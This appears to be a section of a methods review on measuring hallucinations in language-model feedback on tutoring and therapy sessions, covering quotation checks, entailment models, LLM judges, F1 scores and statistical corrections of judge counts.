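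In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis in Applied Health Services Research*, Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to analyse 167 interviews about diabetes care at 12 US health centres. The model had to give a quotation with every summary sentence, and a script checked that the quotation was in the interviews. The researchers found that requiring quotations reduced hallucinations, though they give no figures for this, and saved time compared with reading all the retrieved passages.

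However, the summaries often missed the context or applied one person's remark to a whole health centre. The researchers ended up using the summaries mainly to find useful quotations, and often went back to the transcripts to check what the speaker meant. In feedback on a lesson, the same overgeneralization would turn one impatient remark into "the teacher was impatient with students".

Quotations are least useful for checking claims that something didn't happen. No line can be quoted to support "The tutor never praised effort", so a rule that every claim needs a quotation would remove it even when it is true. A model under that rule might also attach an irrelevant line to meet the requirement. This problem didn't arise in the guideline study because its questions all had answers and its claim filter excluded statements that no information had been found. Ronaghi and colleagues encountered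 it when people at a centre had said little about a topic. The search returned loosely related passages, and the model summarised them as if they were relevant. A researcher doing the same work by hand noted why there was nothing to report.

Quotations can still help refute a claim that something didn't happen. The software could ask a model for the lines that come closest to contradicting the claim, such as "Good, you caught that yourself" (line 7), instead of lines that support it. If the model finds none, the rater still has to read the session.

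### Evidence before the score

A model can also write its claim first and look for a quotation afterwards. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested for this by planting four words in a passage otherwise unrelated to a claim. The baseline model then cited the passage in 2.9% to 14.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. In a tutoring transcript, where the same few words recur often, a model could easily find a line that shares vocabulary with a claim it has already written.

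One remedy is to ask for the evidence first, which Pillai and colleagues tried on therapy transcripts. Expert supervisors had scored 30 hour-long sessions on 60 yes-or-no items, such as whether the therapist reviewed the previous week's homework. In the evidence-first version, the model had to copy out one or two relevant quotations for each item, assess them against the item, and then give a score. In the score-first version, it gave the score and then a one-sentence justification.

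The researchers also varied how many items the model handled at once. These are the kappas with the experts for two of the three models:

| Items handled at once | Qwen3.5-9B, score first | Qwen3.5-9B, evidence first | Gemma 4 26B, score first | Gemma 4 26B, evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 18 or 24 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
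| 24 or 36 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| All 60 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

Putting the evidence first helped Gemma every time, but it clearly helped Qwen only when it handled six items at once. Pillai and colleagues chose that Qwen setup for the rest of their work. Its kappa of 0.46 is well below the 0.71 between two experts on the ten sessions they both scored. Gemma reached 0.50 when a second model criticised its first answers, but it tended to score higher than the experts, while Qwen's average almost exactly matched theirs.

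The score-first prompt also included an instruction not to quote the transcript, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Pillai and colleagues also picked the best of 45 combinations using the same 30 sessions, which probably makes that combination look slightly better than it is.

The kappa also doesn't measure whether the quotations were real. Pillai and colleagues instructed the model in the prompt not to fabricate any, but they don't describe a software check. One item was about whether the therapist's tone of voice was empathetic, which even an accurate quotation from a transcript can't show.

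Missing evidence also causes problems. If the model found no evidence for an item, it could return an empty list and then decide whether the therapist should have done what the item described. If so, the item scored 0. The feedback then focused on the three skill areas with the lowest scores, where empty lists would tend to be most common. A therapist could therefore receive advice to do something she had already done but the model had overlooked, with no quotation for anyone to check. The researchers had also deleted short replies such as "Okay" and "Yeah" from the therapist's side of the transcript, so the version given to the model lacked some signs of listening.

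Three mental health experts rated 30 pieces of this feedback from 1 to 5. Half came from a version that also retrieved passages from the therapy manual:

| What the experts rated | Without the manual | With the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability: gives concrete suggestions | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Clarity: easy to read and follow | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Usefulness: the expert would be comfortable giving it to a supervisee | 4.20 | 4.40 |

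The high scores show that the feedback read well to people who know the field, but neither the scores nor the experts' side-by-side comparison of the two versions measures faithfulness. Checking the quotations behind those 30 pieces against the transcripts would have been a small job and would have tested faithfulness directly.

### Similar scores from different evidence

A model and a person may give a lesson the same score for different reasons. In *LLM-Human Alignment in Evaluating Teacher Questioning Practices*, Hou, Fütterer and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the scores and the evidence separately. They used 28 segments of 16 minutes each from eight German maths lessons. A trained rater had scored the teacher's questions from 1 to 4 and highlighted 149 passages in the process. GPT-4o and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored the same transcripts and had to copy their evidence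 character for character.

| Model and prompt | Agreement on scores (weighted kappa) | Overlap of evidence (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| o1, basic | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| o1, step by step | 0.23 | 0.38 |

GPT-4o's scores were the closest to the rater's, but o1's evidence matched the rater's more closely than GPT-4o's did. Someone who compared only the scores would have picked GPT-4o and assumed that its reasons were better too.

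The F1 of 0.38 doesn't show how differently o1 quoted under the two prompts. With the basic prompt, it found 33% of the rater's highlights, and 45% of its quotations matched one. With step-by-step instructions, it quoted more and found 52% of the highlights, but only 29% of its quotations matched. Measured by characters instead of passages, the overlap was at most 14%, partly because the model and the rater included different amounts of the surrounding talk.

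A quotation that matches no highlight may still be a real and relevant question, so these results are not a hallucination rate. The rater's highlights were working notes, made while scoring several other aspects of the lesson, and the rater skipped some questions that the model quoted. The human scores were also inconsistent. This rater's weighted kappa with colleagues was 0.48, and the average across all 14 raters in the German data was only 0.23.

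Low overlap makes it risky to treat a model's quotations as an explanation of a human score. If a school gives teachers an observer's score with comments from a model, the quotations in those comments may be accurate and still have nothing to do with why the observer gave a 2.

### Will anyone read the quotations?

Chatbot users interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggested that direct excerpts from a source would make answers easier to verify than a bare reference would. However, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system tested. They were mostly satisfied anyway, including with systems whose references were less accurate.

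Tutors would probably see the quotation more often if it were printed beside the claim, because they wouldn't have to click. It is less certain that they would compare the two. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) notes that few studies have compared kinds of supporting information, and cites one in which people were more likely to accept false claims when a language model supplied evidence for them. Tutors might find quotations from their own sessions especially persuasive, because they would recognise the words.

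Paid raters have more reason to look carefully, but they could start trusting the quotations and stop reading the transcript. Researchers could test this by giving raters the same comments with and without quotations, including some comments that pair a false claim with a real quotation, like the four in the fractions table. If raters work faster with quotations but miss more of those false claims, the time saved isn't worth the missed errors.

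## Can a language model do the scoring?

A language model can score thousands of comments in the time a person needs for a few, but it shouldn't score them alone. In tests on feedback, the models missed many of the hallucinations that people found. Those tests also used written assignments or prompts as the source, not session transcripts. A model's count can still be useful if people label a sample of the same comments to see how often the model is wrong.

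### Entailment models

An entailment model compares two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis. It estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Applied to feedback, these match the three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted and unsupported. The method has three steps:

1. Software splits the comment into sentences.
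2. The model takes the transcript as the premise and one sentence as the hypothesis, and returns the three probabilities.
3. Software turns the probabilities into a label. *VeriTrail* (2025), which checks claims against very long sources, tried several cut-offs for this step, from 0.5 to 0.9. A claim counted as fully supported if its entailment probability reached the cut-off.

These models struggle when a sentence depends on its neighbours, as sentences in conversation often do. In an example from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), the premise was that "it" was not implemented until 1998, and the claim named the programming language Plankalkül. The model returned "neutral" because only the previous sentence showed what "it" meant.

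### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions to grade another model's output. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The judge splits the response into claims and decides whether each one is supported, and the hallucination score is

1 − (supported claims / all claims).

The invented comment on the fractions session would score 0.4.

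The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The *HalluScan* judge may use general knowledge as well as the source, so it could accept a claim that is true but does not appear in the transcript. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the judge must use only the source and label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt. Instructing the judge to label doubtful sentences faithful would produce a lower rate from the same comments.

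Neither set of instructions was written for feedback. A model using the *Averaging Bias* prompt would probably mark general advice as unfaithful, because the advice isn't in the transcript. A model that judges feedback needs a separate label for advice, as human raters do.

The language model should also return a verdict on each claim. *FaithLens* (2025) criticises most detectors for giving only a yes or no, which leaves users unable to locate the error.

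### Long sessions and scattered evidence

The entailment model that missed the Plankalkül reference could read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, roughly a tenth of a half-hour session. If software cuts off the rest, the model can't check claims about anything that happened later. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) found this problem with summaries, where the model missed altered facts because the relevant part of the source came after the cutoff. Checking the source piece by piece worked better but took about twenty times as much computation.

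*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides the source at several scales: whole, then in halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths. For each claim, the software keeps the piece that supports it most strongly and, separately, the piece that contradicts it most strongly. The claim's score is

highest entailment probability − highest contradiction probability.

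This finds a relevant line wherever it is, but it can go wrong when people change their minds during a conversation. Take the true claim "The student's answer was seven eighths". Line 8 supports it, but in line 2 the student answers "Four twelfths", which appears to contradict the claim when read alone. The two probabilities could cancel out. If any claim scores zero or less, the method gives the entire response the worst possible score, so a faithful comment could get that score just because the student corrected a mistake.

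Splitting the transcript into small pieces also doesn't help when the evidence is spread across it, as with "The tutor asked four questions" or any claim that something never happened.

LLM judges can usually read a whole session at once. *VeriTrail* even gave two models entire books. But a judge may still overlook the decisive line in a full transcript, and if it is given only the passages a search retrieves, the search may miss that line.

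### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose people and a judge label the same 300 comments:

| | Judge flags it | Judge clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucinated, according to people** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| **Faithful, according to people** | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| **Total** | 90 | 210 | 300 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are hallucinated, here 70 of 90 (78%). Recall is the share of hallucinated comments that the judge flags, here 70 of 100 (70%). F1 combines them:

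F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 74%.

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, but it should be compared with a baseline. A judge that flagged all 300 comments without reading them would have 100% recall and 33% precision, for an F1 of 50%.

The same calculation for faithful comments gives an F1 of 88%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, 81%. It can be high even when the judge does poorly on hallucinations, because faithful comments are more common and easier to label correctly.

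### Project reports: the 2024 detectors

Jia and colleagues measured both how often feedback was hallucinated and how well software could detect it. They had 484 project reports from a graduate programming course, each with an instructor's feedback. They fine-tuned BART, an older language model, on 434 of these pairs, meaning that they trained it further on these examples. They then had it write feedback on the other 50 reports. GPT-4 wrote feedback on the same reports after seeing five examples. Two annotators checked the sentences:

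| System | Contradicted | Unsupported | Total hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BART | 16.0% | 11.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8% | 13.7% | 23.5% |

The totals differ by only 3.6 points, which could easily be chance if each system wrote about 290 sentences, as BART's average length suggests. The gap in contradicted content is better evidence of a real difference, though still borderline. GPT-4 also tended to open with an accurate summary of the report, which lowered its hallucination rate, though Jia and colleagues considered these summaries unhelpful to students.

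For the detection test, they generated five versions of BART's feedback on each report and labelled all 1,430 sentences. They tested an entailment model and GPT-3.5, both as supplied and after fine-tuning on human labels. The last two rows below are baselines calculated from the 29% of sentences that contained hallucinations:

| Detector | F1, hallucinated | F1, faithful | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
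| Entailment model | 39.4 | 76.8 | 58.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 59.9 |
| Fine-tuned entailment model | 54.0 | 85.4 | 69.8 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 57.2 | 86.9 | 72.1 |
| Flag every sentence | 45 | 0 | 22 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 83 | 42 |

Before fine-tuning, the entailment model did worse on hallucinated sentences than flagging every sentence would, and GPT-3.5 barely beat that baseline. Fine-tuning helped both, but the best F1, 57.2, is still low. If precision and recall were equal, the detector with that score would miss 43% of the hallucinated sentences, and 43% of its flags would be false alarms. The margins of error are more than six points either way, so the two fine-tuned detectors are too close to rank.

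Jia and colleagues give the 72.1 in their summary of results, while Chen and colleagues cite the same detector's score as 0.572. Both figures are correct, but only the 0.572 measures how well the detector found hallucinations.

Even that figure may overstate the detector's performance. Jia and colleagues don't report how they split the sentences into training and test sets. If different versions of the feedback on one report ended up in both sets, the detector was tested on near-copies of sentences it had trained on. All the sentences came from BART, so the test also doesn't measure how well the detector would work on GPT-4's feedback.

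The GPT-3.5 prompt included a worked example with six sentences of feedback and their labels, but no project report, so the example could show the model the format of an answer but not how to check a sentence against its source. Jia and colleagues concluded that none of the detectors was reliable enough for practical use, and listed better prompts as future work.

### Statistics exams: fewer errors, counted differently

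A later study found a much lower error rate in GPT-4's feedback. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined 2,389 comments on answers by 70 students to a mock statistics exam in Munich and found errors in 167 of them (6.99%). The error rate was about 11% for comments on wrong answers and under 3% for comments on right ones.

GPT-4 had an easier task here because the instructors supplied the correct solution to every exercise. The percentages also measure different things, since 6.99% is a share of comments and 23.5% is a share of sentences. One researcher screened all the comments and a second checked only those the first had flagged, so any errors the first missed were not counted.

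Herklotz and colleagues called fewer than five of the cases hallucinations, including one in which GPT-4 added birds and fish to a table about cats and dogs. But in the most common error, with 34 cases, GPT-4 explained quartiles using figures from an earlier table instead of the right one. In another 30 cases, it treated a yes-or-no variable as the number of children in a household. Jia and colleagues would probably have called both kinds of error intrinsic hallucinations, because they conflict with the material GPT-4 received. An automated judge can't reproduce a human rate unless it uses the same definition of hallucination.

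### DeanLLM: high accuracy, many misses

More recent judges use stronger models. Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DeanLLM*, the new title of *Dean of LLM Tutors*, tested four OpenAI models as judges of feedback on computer science assignments. Language models had written both the feedback and the student work, which imitated real submissions. The judges labelled the framework's three types of hallucination. In feedback on the fractions session, examples would be:

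- **Input-conflicting** (with the source): "The tutor gave the answer."
- **Context-conflicting** (with itself): praise for letting the student find the answer, followed by criticism for revealing it.
- **Fact-conflicting** (with known facts): "Six eighths is more than seven eighths."

An unsupported claim, such as the one about an earlier session, fits none of these well.

The best judge that relied on a prompt alone was o3-pro, a reasoning model, with an accuracy of 86.0% on the hallucination labels. Qian and colleagues don't print the underlying counts, but accuracy, kappa and F1 together determine them if the test covered 100 comments with three labels each. All the judges' scores then fit a test in which people had marked 62 of the 300 labels as hallucinated:

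| Judge | Accuracy | Labels flagged | Correct flags | Missed, out of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing (baseline) | 79.3% | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 80.7% | 6 | 5 | 57 |
| o3-pro, with examples | 86.0% | 20 | 20 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on labels | 81.3% | 44 | 25 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on labels and explanations | 50.7% | 200 | 57 | 5 |

o3-pro missed two-thirds of the hallucinations, despite an accuracy of 86.0%. The human coders agreed with all 20 of the hallucinations it flagged, but that agreement is suspect. They could consult labels and explanations from o3 and o3-pro while they worked, and this influence may partly explain why they agreed.

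Adding explanations to the training data made GPT-4.1 flag two-thirds of all labels. Qian and colleagues suggest that there were too few explanations and that the output format was too complex. Another possible cause is that coders wrote explanations mainly for difficult cases, especially hallucinations, so the model might have learned that hallucinations are common.

The researchers picked the version fine-tuned on labels alone because it agreed best with people across all 16 qualities they rated, most of which had nothing to do with hallucination. That is the wrong basis for choosing a judge to count hallucinations. Newer models may do much better, but they need the same test.

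### A judge that prefers its own writing

The scaffolding study by Qian and colleagues used a different kind of judge, which picked the better of two messages written to a student. The researchers paired each message that contained a hallucination with a clean one written from the same prompt, which gave 80 pairs. They showed the judge each pair in both orders.

GPT-4 Turbo picked the clean message 70% of the time (confidence interval 63% to 77%). GPT-3.5 Turbo picked it 48% of the time and Gemini Pro 52%, no better than guessing.

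GPT-4 Turbo's result may have little to do with detecting hallucinations. Across the whole study, it preferred its own messages to the other models' about 76% of the time. The coders found no hallucinations in its messages, so it must have written the clean message in 48 of the 80 pairs. If it chose its own message 76% of the time in those pairs and chose at random in the rest, it would score about 66%, well within the confidence interval. It may also have preferred its own messages because they were better in other ways, since the prompt asked about overall quality instead of hallucination.

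The judges had other biases. When the researchers swapped the order of two messages, GPT-4 Turbo chose the same message only 71% of the time. All three models tended to favour messages that exceeded the word limit, even though this broke the instructions.

Pairwise judging is also unsuitable for measuring a hallucination rate, because one comment wins even if both contain hallucinations. It can still help a system choose which of two comments to send.

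### Agreement with an instructor is not faithfulness

Some automated scores use precision, recall and F1 for a different purpose. *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) collected 564 drafts of student writing with their instructors' comments. Its scoring method splits a model's feedback into separate points, rates how similar each is to each of the instructor's points, and pairs the points one-to-one for the best overall match. Precision is roughly the share of the model's feedback that matches the instructor's, and recall is roughly the share of the instructor's feedback that the model also gives.

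None of the 74 combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 above 0.4. These scores don't show that most of the feedback was hallucinated, because a true and useful point lowers precision if the instructor didn't make it. A false statement can also earn partial credit if it concerns the same passage as an instructor's comment. The method measures how well a model's feedback matches an instructor's, so a study of faithfulness needs to check the feedback against the source.

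### Judges can invent their reasons

A judge's explanation can contain hallucinations too. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) had six models rate feedback on high-school biology answers and give reasons. The models were given no textbook, class content or teacher's explanation. One Qwen model still justified its rating by stating that the feedback agreed with the teacher's explanation, and GPT-5 wrote that the feedback was consistent with the textbook and class content.

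The prompt may have encouraged this, because it told the models to respond as the student who received the feedback, and a student would have a teacher and a textbook. Furuhashi and colleagues describe "multiple cases" but don't report a rate. Still, the finding is a good reason not to accept a judge's verdict just because its explanation sounds specific. Software can at least check any lines the judge quotes.

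The models also rated some feedback much higher than the students did. The researchers examined 92 ratings in which at least two models were more than a point above the students' average on a three-point scale. The largest group, 34 ratings, was for feedback designed to cover everything needed to reach the answer. A model judge with the same bias could score long, detailed comments too leniently.

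### Correcting the judge's count

If a judge's errors are predictable, researchers can correct its total count of hallucinated comments without correcting its verdict on each one. Suppose a judge flags 30% of a large set of comments, and a human-labelled sample shows that it flags 70% of hallucinated comments and leaves 90% of faithful ones unflagged, as in the table of 300.

Let θ be the true share of hallucinated comments. The judge correctly flags 70% of that share and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so

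0.70θ + 0.10(1 − θ) = 0.30.

This simplifies to 0.60θ = 0.20, so θ is one third, or about 33%. The judge's estimate of 30% was slightly too low because its missed hallucinations outnumbered its false alarms.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper. With *p* for the share flagged, *q*₁ for the share of hallucinated comments caught and *q*₀ for the share of faithful comments cleared,

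θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes the same formula using the false alarm rate, here 10%: (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10). The formula assumes that the judge flags hallucinated comments more often than faithful ones.

The corrected figure is only as precise as the human sample behind it. With 300 labelled comments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 40%, even if the judge has scored a million others. If those 300 are a random sample of the comments being studied, the human labels alone do slightly better:

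| Method | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 27% to 40% |
| Human labels alone | 28% to 39% |
| PPI++ | 29% to 38% |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes PPI++, which starts from the human rate and uses the judge to adjust it:

human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample).

If the judge flags 33% of the sample but only 30% of all comments, hallucinations are probably slightly overrepresented in the sample, so the estimate is adjusted down. The weight λ, about 0.63 in this example, depends on how closely the judge's flags match the human labels.

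PPI++ is therefore the better choice when the labelled comments are a random sample of the comments being evaluated. The Rogan–Gladen correction is mainly useful when the labelled comments come from a different set, but it then depends on the judge having the same error rates on both sets.

A weak judge makes the correction unstable because the correction then divides by a number close to zero. In the DeanLLM test, GPT-4.1 without examples caught about 8% of the hallucinations and raised almost no false alarms. At those rates, a change of one point in the share flagged would move the corrected estimate by 13 points.

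The formula can't correct a judge that flags nothing, because it then returns zero or less. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, a judge reported no defects in one set of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23.

*Catching One in Five* also warns against using a catch rate measured on sentences to correct a count of comments, because a comment with three hallucinated sentences gives the judge three chances to flag it.

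### When error rates change

Suppose the judge moves to a new set of sessions, where the true rate is still 33%, but researchers keep using the old error rates:

| What changes in the new setting | Judge flags | "Corrected" estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 33% |
| The judge catches 50% of hallucinated comments, not 70% | 23% | 22% |
| The judge clears 80% of faithful comments, not 90% | 37% | 44% |

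Longer sessions could lower the catch rate, since the judge has more text to search. Comments with more interpretation could increase false alarms. Neither change would show in the judge's output.

A judge's error rates can also differ between the systems being compared. In testing, the DeanLLM researchers' fine-tuned judge wrongly flagged about 8% of the labels that people considered clean. When they then used it to score feedback from ten models, it flagged only 0.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's comments and 1% of GPT-4.1's. At the test's false alarm rate, it would have flagged about 8% of their comments even if neither model had hallucinated. Weaker models' feedback, or something else in the test comments, probably triggered more false alarms. Applying the same correction for false alarms to all ten models would give the best ones negative hallucination rates.

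Other researchers acknowledge the same gap in their work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide which points in reviews of scientific papers were similar. The judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. None of the labelled pairs came from two human-written reviews, so the researchers had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for such pairs, an assumption they call "plausible but untested".

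*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that adding more labels from the old setting narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the assumption. It reports differences between conditions of 2.3, 7.0 and 16.7 percentage points. If the rate in each condition could be off by five points, a difference could be off by ten, so only the direction of the largest difference is certain.

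Small changes in the judge's error rates matter most when hallucinations are rare. At a true rate of 7%, similar to the error rate in the statistics exams, the judge in the example would flag 14% of comments, and about two-thirds of those flags would be false. If its false alarm rate rose from 10% to 12%, the corrected estimate would rise from 7% to 10%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the human-labelled sample by the same random procedure as the data being measured. For session feedback, that means labelling a new sample whenever the feedback model, the rubric or the type of session changes.

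### Correcting a three-level scale

Two error rates are enough for a yes-or-no label, but not for the none, partial and full scale. Mistaking "full" for "partial" affects the totals differently from mistaking it for "none", so researchers need a full confusion table, which shows how often the judge gives each grade to comments of each human grade. Here is an invented one:

| Human grade | Judge: none | Judge: partial | Judge: full |
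|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Partial | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Full | 5% | 35% | 60% |

If the true shares are 60% none, 30% partial and 10% full, the judge will report 66.5%, 23.3% and 10.2%. To work backwards, researchers write one equation for each grade the judge gives. With *n*, *h* and *f* for the true shares of none, partial and full,

0.90*n* + 0.40*h* + 0.05*f* = 0.665

0.08*n* + 0.50*h* + 0.35*f* = 0.233

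0.02*n* + 0.10*h* + 0.60*f* = 0.102

and the solution is 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

The judge's uncorrected total for "full" was almost right, but only because its errors happened to cancel out. About four in ten of the comments it labeled fully hallucinated were not, and it missed a similar number that were. A school that used the judge's grades to decide which comments to delete would often delete the wrong ones.

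Merging "partial" and "full" into a single "hallucinated" label makes the judge's catch rate depend on the ratio of partial to full cases. This judge flags 60% of partly hallucinated comments and 95% of fully hallucinated ones. With three times as many partial cases as full ones, it catches 69% overall. The same judge would catch 78% if there were equal numbers of each.

The full table needs more human labels, particularly for the rarest grade. A random sample of 300 comments would contain only about 30 that are fully hallucinated, so the 60% in the bottom row would be uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. If the scale also has a code for comments with nothing to check, the table needs another row and column.
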